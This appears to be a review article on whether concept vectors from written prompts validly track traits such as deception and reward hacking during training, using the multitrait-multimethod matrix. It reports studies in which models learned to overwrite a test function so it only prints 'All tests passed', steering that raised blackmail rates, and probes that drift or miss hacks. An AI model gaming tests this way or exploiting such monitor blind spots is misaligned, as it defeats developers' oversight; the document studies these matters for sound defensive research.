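# Do concept vectors from written prompts measure the behavior seen during training?

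## What a concept vector is and how it is used to watch training

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal state that researchers take to represent a concept or trait, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts). They use it to reduce that state to a single score for the trait. Most concept vectors are made from text written for the purpose, such as sentences about deceiving people contrasted with sentences about being honest, or an instruction to lie contrasted with an instruction to tell the truth. A vector made this way is a written-prompt vector.

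Developers use these vectors to watch models during training. Suppose a developer makes a deception vector before training, reads the score at regular intervals and sees it rise. The model may be becoming deceptive, or it may only have taken up a more dramatic tone. Either could raise the score, because the sentences used to make the vector probably differed in tone and vocabulary as well as in honesty. To tell these apart, the developer has to know whether the score agrees with other measures of deception (convergent validity) and whether it stays the same when something other than deception changes (discriminant validity). Both depend on how the developer made the vector.

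### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model used throughout this literature, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation, according to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026).

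Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the average activation over deceptive examples, mean(h+), is (4, 1, 3), and the average over honest examples, mean(h−), is (1, 1, −1). The difference in means is

v = mean(h+) − mean(h−) = (3, 0, 4).

The middle number is 0 because both groups have the same value there. The vector has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), which points in the same direction but has length 1.

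**Projection** scores a new activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the vector and adding the results. An activation of (2, 7, 1) scores 0.6×2 + 0×7 + 0.8×1 = 2. If the same prompt yields (3, 7, 4) later in training, the score rises to 5, and the developer's chart shows this increase.

**A linear probe** is a classifier that also computes a weighted sum of the numbers, but a learning algorithm picks the weights that best separate labeled examples. With weights of (0.6, 0, 0.8) and an offset of −3, the two activations above score −1 and 2, which the logistic function converts to deception probabilities of 0.27 and 0.88. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* fits its probe this way, then averages the scores over a response's tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

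**Steering** means adding the vector to the model's activations while it generates text. Adding twice the unit vector to (2, 7, 1) gives (3.2, 7, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2 to 4. Researchers steer to check that a direction affects what the model does. The effects can be large. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, reports that steering slightly toward "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail in one test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, from 22% to 72%. Such results are weaker support for using the vector as a monitor than they appear, because steering can cause a behavior even if the model usually produces it through a different mechanism. In that case, the score would not change when the behavior occurs without steering.

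**Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For (3, 0, 4) and (4, 0, 3) it is 0.96, and for (3, 0, 4) and (0, 5, 0) it is 0. In 3,584 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance. Even at 0.3, though, 91% of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector.

**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen trait example scores higher than a randomly chosen non-trait example. If two deceptive answers score 5 and 3 and two honest ones score 4 and 1, the deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, the developer cannot tell from a high AUROC what score should count as alarming.

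### Reading the score during training

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into what *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes as one particular character, the helpful AI Assistant. Post-training mostly uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because nobody specifies these answers in advance, training can also favor reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing the intended task.

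Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used trait vectors to monitor for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave across unrelated subjects. Testing for it directly takes a lot of compute because it means generating and grading answers at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training). So they computed seven trait vectors once, from the model before fine-tuning, for traits including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current model without generating answers, averaged the activations at the last input token, projected the average onto each vector and subtracted the starting score.

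Nghiem and colleagues' monitor performed well on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning datasets it had not seen, missing 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raising false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. It relied on a statistical model of which pattern across the seven trait scores accompanied misbehavior. They had fitted that model to earlier training runs where they measured the misbehavior directly. When they tried a single "evil" vector with the same kind of calibration, it missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of safe ones. They also trained models on matched sets of harmless and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmless set moved the scores 72% as far as the dangerous set did but produced almost no misaligned answers. A developer with one vector and no calibration runs is therefore in a much worse position than one with the full monitor, and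 Nghiem and colleagues advise against reading the seven traits as separate measurements of behavior.

### Two recipes for a written-prompt vector

The simpler recipe uses contrastive pairs, meaning pairs of texts that should differ only in whether they express the trait. For *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which follows concept vectors through reinforcement learning on coding problems, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of evaluation. In one deception pair, the first speaker resolves to hide its intentions and pretend to cooperate, and the second resolves to be open about them and work toward the stated goal. The researchers record the model's activation at the last token of each sentence, when it has read the whole sentence. They then subtract the activation for the sentence without the trait from the activation for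 the sentence with it, and average the differences over 60 pairs. They kept the other 20 pairs for a check, and for every concept the trait sentence scored higher in all 20. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) follows the same steps for the Big Five personality traits, with 200 pairs per trait matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

A perfect score on the 20 held-out pairs shows only that the vector separates sentences of that type, because those pairs came from the same set as the other 60. The model also writes nothing in this method. It reads sentences in which a speaker openly states a plan to deceive, whereas a model that was really deceiving someone would have reason to hide its plan.

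The other common recipe produces persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Here the model acts the trait out. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and several other groups have reproduced the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Write opposed system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation), one set telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to do the opposite.
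2. Ask the model the same questions under both and collect its answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues crossed 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 answers per persona.
3. Have an LLM judge, a second language model, grade every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and throw out the failures. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair only if the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and its opposite scores below 50.
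4. Average each remaining answer's activations over its tokens, average again over answers, and subtract one side from the other.

Methods that share this name differ in their details. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of each vector, from the average over the response, the average over the prompt, and the last token of the prompt. Its experiments use the response average. Nghiem and colleagues use the last token of the input, after the model has received the instruction but before it acts on it. The amount of data also varies. Lu and colleagues gave each of 275 roles five system prompts and 240 questions, for a total of 1,200 answers per role.

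Persona vectors have one clear advantage over sentence pairs: the text is on-policy, meaning that the model under study generated it. But the model was still following instructions when it did so. The judge's filter doesn't fix this and arguably makes it worse, because on the trait side it keeps the answers in which the model did as instructed.

### Vectors from real behavior, and why they are scarce

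A behavior-derived vector uses the same subtraction on transcripts in which the model showed the trait without being told to, so the labels can't come from the instructions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) labels an instructed example as deceptive if its system prompt included an instruction to deceive. The scenarios for the spontaneous examples contained only an incentive to deceive, so an LLM judge had to read each response and decide whether the model had deceived.

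That is slow and takes a lot of computing when the behavior takes more than a sentence to show, whereas someone can write eighty pairs of sentences in an afternoon. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built a reward-hacking vector from 103 transcripts of a model working on programming tasks, some with deliberately broken tests that the model could pass only by cheating. It cheated successfully in 42. Each transcript took about three hours on a high-end graphics processor and ran to roughly 80,000 tokens, and a judge model then had to mark which sentence-sized segments contained the hacking. Against human labels, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.784 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), so its labels contain a fair number of mistakes.

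Another reason to use written prompts is that they are available on the first day of training, for any trait the developer can describe. Wu and Tang left trained classifiers out of their comparison of defenses because these need labeled hacks to learn from, and a developer at the start of a run may have none. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, dismiss another family of screening methods for a similar reason: "before fine-tuning there is no behaviour to trace". But they also point out that vectors chosen in advance cannot flag a failure that nobody anticipated.

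### What the subtraction removes

Subtraction removes whatever is equally present on both sides. If a deceptive answer and an honest answer both concern a lost wallet, the parts of the activation related to wallets cancel, just as the middle number did in the example above. The effects of a shared question, language and chat format cancel too. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) uses two templates that are identical except for one label naming the required style, so any difference in activation at the same token must come from the label.

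The vector includes any difference between the two sides, whether or not it relates to the trait. A model trained to be honest would be honest without being told to, but an instruction to deceive is unusual for it, so the difference includes obedience to a strange request. Villains in role-play tend to have a recognizable tone and talk about secrets and schemes, and their answers may be longer or shorter. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, list length, syntax, shared wording, answer format and task framing among the usual differences, and warn that a vector "may encode artifacts rather than the intended concept". Their filters kept about 130 of every 500 candidate pairs, even though they were only trying to separate closely related words such as "bank" and "treasury". One of the filters' rules rejects a pair if one side is more than two tokens longer.

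In the toy example, suppose that the first number in the vector (3, 0, 4) reflects deception and the third reflects a theatrical tone. When the activation went from (2, 7, 1) to (3, 7, 4), the developer's score rose from 2 to 5. Deception contributed 0.6 of that rise and tone contributed 2.4. In a real model, no single number stands for tone, so nobody can calculate the split this way.

More careful processing helps somewhat. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to write, 1,200 for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The vectors still responded at times to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers found the directions that accounted for half the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts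 and removed those directions from the vectors. They think some confounds probably remain.

Comparing each reading with a carefully matched control does not guarantee the right measurement either. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues prepared two training datasets for each of 12 false facts. One came from instructions to assert the falsehood, the other from a description of a world in which it was true. They projected each dataset onto eight persona vectors and subtracted the score of a control dataset written the same way about the true fact, to cancel the effect of the framing. Both false datasets scored above their controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, by similar amounts. Yet for 11 of the 12 facts, training on the dataset from instructions made the model more misaligned than training on the one from a world description. The scores reflected that the data was false but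 did not show which dataset would cause more misalignment.

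## Testing whether two vectors measure the same trait

A developer with a single vector cannot tell how much of its score comes from the trait and how much from the way researchers elicited it. A second vector for the same trait helps only a little. Suppose that a deception vector from written sentences and another from role instructions have a cosine of 0.5. Both may reflect deception, or only the melodramatic wording people use when they write about it. Separating these explanations requires vectors for several traits, with several methods for each. Psychologists developed this comparison for personality tests in the 1950s.

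### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called every test a "trait-method unit". A questionnaire about honesty measures honesty to some degree, but the answers also depend on how readily a person agrees with printed statements. The same habit affects that person's answers about courage or thrift, so two questionnaires can correlate even if the traits are unrelated. Method variance is the part of the scores that comes from the procedure.

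Their remedy was to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each and to write down the correlation between every pair of measures. They gave four criteria for reading the resulting table:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. This is the evidence for convergent validity.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between measures that have neither trait nor method in common.
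3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method. If anxiety and shyness are the closest pair in questionnaires, they should also be the closest pair in observers' ratings.

Criteria 2 to 4 concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske applied the criteria to data from earlier studies, including some of their own, and most of the data met them poorly. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Each child's four ratings of a classmate probably reflected one general opinion.

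Researchers rarely noticed such problems because they usually published only part of the table, measuring either one trait by two methods or several traits by one method. Campbell and Fiske show how this can mislead with a study of attitudes toward authority. In interviews, attitudes toward fathers and toward bosses correlated at 0.64, which on its own would suggest a general attitude toward authority. When the researchers compared the interviews with a checklist, the father-boss correlations fell to 0.19 and 0.08, and the two measures of attitude toward the boss correlated at −0.10. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor leaves the same gap because it measures all seven of its traits by one method.

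The paper also treats reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. By that standard, Wu and Tang's perfect score on 20 held-out sentence pairs measures reliability.

### The same matrix for concept vectors

Cosine similarity replaces correlation when the measurements are vectors. For example, a study could measure two traits, deception and sycophancy, with four methods: written sentences, role instructions, real incentives and training transcripts. That gives eight vectors and 28 pairs. The matrix below uses invented numbers and shows only two of the methods. Each number in parentheses is a repeat reliability, which is the cosine similarity between two vectors made for the same trait with the same method but from separate examples.

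| | Deception, sentences | Sycophancy, sentences | Deception, transcripts | Sycophancy, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, sentences | (0.95) | | | |
| Sycophancy, sentences | 0.60 | (0.95) | | |
| Deception, transcripts | 0.20 | 0.05 | (0.70) | |
| Sycophancy, transcripts | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | (0.75) |

The deception vectors from sentences and from transcripts have a cosine of 0.20. Pairs that share neither trait nor method have cosines of 0.05 and 0.10, so the two deception vectors do have something specific to deception in common. But the sentence vectors for deception and sycophancy have a cosine of 0.60, and the transcript vectors for the two traits have a cosine of 0.35. Both are higher than the 0.20 for deception and the 0.25 between the two sycophancy vectors. A developer who used the sentence vector for deception would therefore mostly be measuring something that all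 the sentence vectors share. Checking whether the two methods give the same pattern of similarities among traits would take at least three traits, because two traits form only one pair.

The choice of methods and traits affects how much such a table can show. Campbell and Fiske advise picking methods with no prior reason to share method variance. Written sentences and role instructions are a poor choice on their own, since someone names the trait openly in both. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including traits that should be unrelated. Deception and sycophancy are not an ideal pair, because flattery often involves saying false things. A trait such as formality would make a cleaner comparison.

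A researcher can only show that a measure differs from the other traits in the table, so the test can never rule out every alternative. If the main worry is theatrical tone, the table needs a vector for it. Whether tone then counts as a trait or as part of the method depends on the researcher's purpose. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about the habit of agreeing with statements, which some psychologists study and others treat as a source of error. Similarly, a language model's obedience to a strange instruction can be either the trait under study or part of the method.

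### A trait part and a method part

A simple model shows where these patterns come from. Write each vector as

v = α·a(trait) + β·b(method) + noise

where a(trait) is a direction that depends only on the trait and b(method) is a direction that depends only on the method. Let v, a and b all have length 1, and let the different parts be perpendicular to one another. The squared sizes of the three parts then add up to 1. The cosine between two such vectors is the sum of the products of their matching parts, because perpendicular parts contribute nothing:

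- same trait, different methods: α²
- different traits, same method: β²
- different traits and different methods: 0

The method contributes more than the trait when β² is greater than α². Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose the same division for language-model test scores in *Coordinates of Capability*, treating each observed score as the sum of trait, method and error. They do not test the framework on data.

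Suppose α² is 0.2 and β² is 0.6. Then α is about 0.45 and β is about 0.77, so shifting the model's activations along the method direction raises the score about 1.7 times as much as shifting them equally far along the trait direction.

Real vectors will not fit the model exactly. Methods can differ in how much of the trait they pick up, and the same-trait cosine is then the product of the two α values. Related traits also raise cosines, whatever the methods. If the trait directions for deception and manipulation have a cosine of 0.5 and α² is 0.2, every deception-manipulation pair gains 0.1. This gain can be seen in pairs with different methods, where no shared method adds to the cosine. Campbell and Fiske estimate method variance from the difference between same-method and different-method correlations. In their made-up table, two traits correlate at 0.51 under one method and 0.22 across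 two methods, and they attribute the gap to the method. In the invented matrix above, the corresponding gap, between 0.60 and the values of 0.05 and 0.10, is much wider.

That estimate fails if the two methods overlap. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. The psychologist Philip Vernon attributed 61% of the systematic variance in its scores to a general factor, which could be practical competence or skill at multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske conclude that researchers can usually hope only for "relative validity", meaning agreement on a trait beyond whatever the methods share.

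The model also does not account for a method that affects each trait differently. An instruction to deceive might bring out a villain's voice, while an instruction to flatter might bring out a cheerful one. Neither voice would raise the cosine between the two vectors, but each would lower its vector's cosine with a vector from real behavior. A method can therefore distort the vectors even when the cosines between its vectors for different traits are low.

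### Chance and noise

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a spread of about 1/√d. If the first direction lies along an axis, the cosine is one coordinate of a unit vector in the second direction. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, which makes a typical coordinate about 1/√d in size. For d = 8,192, the spread is 0.011, so a cosine of 0.05 is more than four times the spread expected by chance.

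A cosine higher than random directions would produce is weak evidence that two vectors measure the same trait, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for activations in an 8,192-dimensional space. Cosines between random directions confined to 100 dimensions have a spread of 0.1, about nine times the spread in the full space. Two vectors can also have a cosine above chance if the text showing the trait was longer or more dramatic in both datasets. A better baseline for a same-trait cosine is the set of cosines between pairs in the matrix that share neither trait nor method.

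Sampling noise has the opposite effect and makes vectors look less alike than they are. Each vector is an average over a limited number of examples, and a fresh set of examples would give a slightly different result. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise is nearly perpendicular to everything else, so the cosine r between two repeats is roughly the share of the vector's squared length that is repeatable. When a researcher compares two noisy vectors, noise shrinks the true cosine by a factor of √(r₁·r₂). Dividing by that factor reverses the shrinkage:

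corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r₁·r₂)

Charles Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in 1904. Suppose a deception vector from sentences has a repeat reliability of 0.9, one from transcripts has a reliability of 0.5, and their cosine is 0.45. The corrected value is 0.45/√(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67, so much of the apparent disagreement came from having too few transcripts. The correction changes the invented matrix only slightly, raising the deception cosine from 0.20 to 0.25 and the sentence cosine between traits from 0.60 to 0.63. The same-trait correlations in the schoolchildren's ratings also stay low, rising only to between 0.18 and 0.28.

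*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests how many examples a stable vector needs by comparing vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples, using Llama 2 7B Chat. For most of its datasets, the cosine with the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures somewhat overstate stability, because the small samples were part of the 500. Under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.9 with such a reference corresponds to only about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100. Researchers can write more sentence pairs to get a more stable vector, but Meek and colleagues had only 42 successful hacks to work with.

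This correction removes only random noise. If both repeats use the same instruction to deceive, the effects of its wording also repeat, so they count as reliable.

### Four kinds of agreement

Cosine compares directions, but a developer who watches training reads scores, and two vectors that point in different directions can give nearly the same scores. The correlation between the scores from v₁ and v₂ is

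v₁ᵀΣv₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣv₁ · v₂ᵀΣv₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the activation, and its other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. If every number varied equally and independently, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

Suppose two numbers have variances of 100 and 1 and no covariance, so Σ = diag(100, 1). The vectors v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so they point slightly away from each other. Yet the correlation between their scores is (100 × 0.36 − 0.64) / (100 × 0.36 + 0.64) = 35.36 / 36.64, or about 0.97, because both vectors give the first number the same weight and that number accounts for nearly all the variance in each score.

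Suppose the first number reflects the length of an answer and the second reflects deception. On ordinary text, both vectors' scores rise and fall with length, so a researcher might conclude that the vectors are interchangeable. If training then raises the deception number by 2 and leaves length unchanged, the first vector's score rises by 1.6 and the second vector's score falls by 1.6. The researcher can detect this difference by calculating the correlation between the scores on texts of similar length, or more generally on texts where the suspected nuisance variable stays constant.

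With suitable data, the score correlation is still more informative than the cosine. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses this correlation, under the name Mahalanobis cosine similarity, to predict how well a truthfulness probe from one domain works in another. The correlation explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across domains, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The covariance Σ came from test data with both truthful and untruthful examples, so the trait contributed to the variation. Everyday chats might contain very little deception, and a score correlation using Σ from those chats would then mostly compare how the vectors respond to other things.

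A separate test is whether two vectors agree in steering, meaning that adding either one to the activations changes the model's behavior in the same way and by a similar amount. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best detects a concept also steers best toward it. In three models, they built a series of directions, starting with the plain difference in means and increasingly adjusting it for how widely examples vary within each class. They compared steering effects while holding side effects equal, measuring side effects as the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

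The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 for truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best detector steered about as well as the difference in means for sentiment, but had only 21% to 64% of its steering effect for truthfulness. Written-prompt vectors are usually plain differences in means, so strong steering results may be little evidence that their scores are accurate.

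Steering can also change a model's internal readout of a concept without making the model name that concept more often. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tests vectors for 53 mathematical concepts. Steering moved the readout of the intended concept in the right direction for 48 of them in a 32-billion-parameter model and for 36 in the 7-billion-parameter version. In the smaller model, the concept's name still appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words, with or without steering. The paper concludes that steering is "at best a weak validation" of such vectors.

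For monitoring, the most important comparison is between a vector's score and separately measured behavior. A vector can do badly here even after calibration, as Nghiem and colleagues' "evil" vector did. Two vectors can also predict behavior equally well while measuring different traits. If deception and a dramatic tone increase together in every training run a developer has tried, a vector for either will predict deception. To distinguish the two vectors, the test has to include runs where only tone or only honesty changes.

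### When the model merges two traits

Vectors for two supposedly different traits may have a high cosine because the model itself does not keep the traits apart, so a high cosine is not always evidence against the vectors. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studies two properties that logicians separate. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion is plausible, in the paper's sense, if it is true in the real world. For example, the argument "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false.

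Ten models judged whether such arguments were valid, and the plausibility of the conclusions affected their verdicts. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered without reasoning first, it was right about all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones. It was right about 98% of the invalid arguments with implausible conclusions but only 67.5% of those with plausible ones. The average of these two gaps is a content effect of 0.348, on a scale from 0 (plausibility had no influence) to 1 (plausibility determined every verdict).

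Bertolazzi and colleagues then calculated a difference-in-means vector for each property at the last token before the verdict. In their two main models, the validity and plausibility vectors had cosines of 0.48 to 0.64. Both vectors came from two-way questions with similar wording, which could have produced the similarity, so they made two control vectors. One came from questions that used the same vocabulary but asked which of two terms names the broader category, and its cosine with the validity vector was 0.10 to 0.13. The other came from questions about harmful requests, and its cosine with the validity vector was −0.12 to −0.17. Adding either the validity or the plausibility vector at certain late layers also flipped verdicts about the other property. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a higher cosine between these two vectors was associated with a larger content effect (regression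 coefficient 0.557, p = 0.017).

This is good evidence that at least part of the overlap lies in the model, but "valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and neither control has an equivalent pair. A shared direction for approval could raise the cosine and explain why each vector flips the other verdict. The overlap also does not make the mistake inevitable. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reasoned step by step, its content effect fell to 0.096, but across the ten models the cosines were about the same with and without reasoning. The models' errors are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on the choice of vector.

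The same check applies to deception and sycophancy. If models that flatter more also deceive more when the two behaviors are measured separately, a high cosine between the vectors may accurately reflect how the traits are related. If the behaviors don't vary together, the high cosine more likely comes from the method used to make the vectors.

A low cosine between two vectors for the same trait is also ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing. For example, an instruction to lie and an incentive to lie could cause a model to make false statements through different internal processes. Both vectors would then be correct, but the word "deception" would cover two different things. This would still be a problem for developers, because the vector from instructions would miss deception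 that arises from incentives.

### Self-reports and behavior

Researchers have used the matrix on language models, though mostly on their answers and not their activations. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compares two personality questionnaires. In both, the model rates statements about itself, so agreement between them is closer to reliability than to validity.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used methods that differ more. Four models played 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Each persona filled in a questionnaire about itself, chose what to do in 30 everyday scenarios and wrote free answers that an LLM judge scored. The researchers compared the three methods on six traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination, in 360 tests. Scores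 for the same trait correlated significantly across methods in 99% of the tests. This correlation was higher than those between different traits measured by different methods in 79% of the tests, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three in every test, while the correlation for creative imagination was higher than the same-method correlations in only 18%.

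These results are much better than those for the schoolchildren. But the three methods were less independent than they seem, because the same model produced all the answers from the same description of the persona. When that description was only raw dialogue, the models' behavior correlated with their self-reports at 0.65 to 0.78, depending on the model, and with outside ratings of the character at only 0.47 to 0.55. The outside ratings were rough, which accounts for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot rule out a bias common to everything one model writes.

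Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, left out the assigned personas and asked models about their own habits. Each of 25 models rated 240 statements 30 times. The statements described typical chatbot behavior, such as refusing borderline requests or adding unrequested detail. The answers formed five traits with high internal reliability (at least 0.93). Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models. For the five traits, 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three LLM judges rated all of them.

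People and judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at just 0.09. Noise in the ratings does not explain the low correlation. After Spearman's correction, the correlations for four of the five traits stayed between −0.18 and 0.26, and only verbosity rose substantially, from 0.40 to 0.71. Guardedness, a tendency to refuse and be cautious, had the most reliable human ratings, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. The self-reports were also inconsistent across formats. Contreras also wrote multiple-choice scenarios for the same behaviors, and the models' scores on those correlated with their ratings of the statements at −0.07.

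With 25 models, the estimate for any one trait is imprecise. Commercial assistants may also differ less than 75 assorted characters do, which would lower the correlations. Even so, a strong method effect would produce this contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results. Self-description and behavior agreed when one prompt dictated both, but mostly did not when the model was left to its usual character. A written-prompt vector comes from a model that has been told how to behave, but a developer wants to use it on a model left to its usual character.

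In Contreras's data, models' self-reports of responsiveness (roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user) correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. That difference rests on one test with a p-value of 0.04, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, LLM judges and models describing themselves share a bias that people do not. Persona vectors already depend on an LLM judge to select which answers to keep. Agreement between such a vector and a judge's later ratings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with human ratings, or with events that a program can count, such as edits to a test file.

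## Vectors from written sentences, followed through training that produced reward hacking

Wu and Tang compared vectors from written prompts with behavior that a program can count. They trained two small models on programming problems and let the models replace the function that ran the tests. A replaced test function is visible in the code, so they could measure hacking without an LLM judge or a self-report. Their vectors came from sentences about other subjects, such as support tickets and satisfaction surveys. The two methods therefore have very little in common, as Campbell and Fiske recommend for a test of convergent validity.

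### How the models came to hack

The models were Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion). Both date from late 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became routine in post-training, so they probably had not already learned to hack rewards from such training. The problems were medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers, or rollouts, to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

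Wu and Tang adapted the environment from *Steering RL Training*, an earlier experiment on the model Qwen3-4B. In the original, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but not that its answer can define a function with the same name, which then replaces the real one. Wu and Tang kept this loophole and did not instruct their models to use it.

Both models went through three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds. In many rollouts during roughly the first 10 training steps, the models replaced the test function but gained nothing, because they wrote test cases that their own solutions failed. In one example, Llama wrote a test that expected the list 1, 3, 4 from a function that returned an empty list. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, usually without success. Then they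 began replacing the test function again, with one that only printed a message such as "All tests passed." These answers earned the full 3.5 points and soon dominated training.

The models seem to have returned to hacking because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, though Llama, which solved fewer, still did. Limiting how many correct answers could count toward each update made both models return to hacking sooner.

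### The sentence pairs

The table shows the contrasting part of one pair for each concept.

| Concept | With the concept | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-taking (a metric that counts closed tickets) | "I can maximize my score by closing without fixing" | "I should fix the underlying problem properly" |
| Deception (a response to a request) | "secretly designed to serve my hidden agenda" | "openly serves the stated goal" |
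| Evaluation awareness (a question to answer) | "I should behave as if I am being judged" | "I should reason through it on its own merits" |

Wu and Tang took activations from layers 60% to 75% of the way through each model. The perfect score on the 20 held-out pairs, which measures reliability, held at every layer in that range. The check was also easy, because each pair compared two sentences on the same subject. It never compared a sentence about tickets with one about surveys, whereas a monitor has to compare answers to many different problems.

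### Stability across checkpoints

A vector made before training could go out of date if training changes how the model represents the concept. Wu and Tang therefore remade each vector from two trained models, one that had access to the tests during training and one that didn't. Every new vector had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original, so the direction for each set of sentences had hardly changed. This is a kind of repeat reliability, using the same sentences at a different checkpoint. It has no bearing on whether a vector measures shortcut-taking, because a vector for theatrical tone could be just as stable.

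Scores can also drift while the vector stays the same. Suppose training adds the same shift c to every activation. The shift cancels in the subtraction:

(h+ + c) − (h− + c) = h+ − h−

The vector d is unchanged, but every projection onto it changes by c·d. The score would therefore change even though the cosine between the old and new vectors was 1. In Wu and Tang's runs without access to the tests, the shortcut score showed no trend, so coding practice alone does not seem to cause such a drift. It could still occur when models learn to hack.

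*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a run in which a probe's readings drifted throughout training even though the model did not learn to hack. The researchers were penalizing answers that the probe flagged, so training favored lower readings. They expect the probe would have misclassified any hacks that appeared later.

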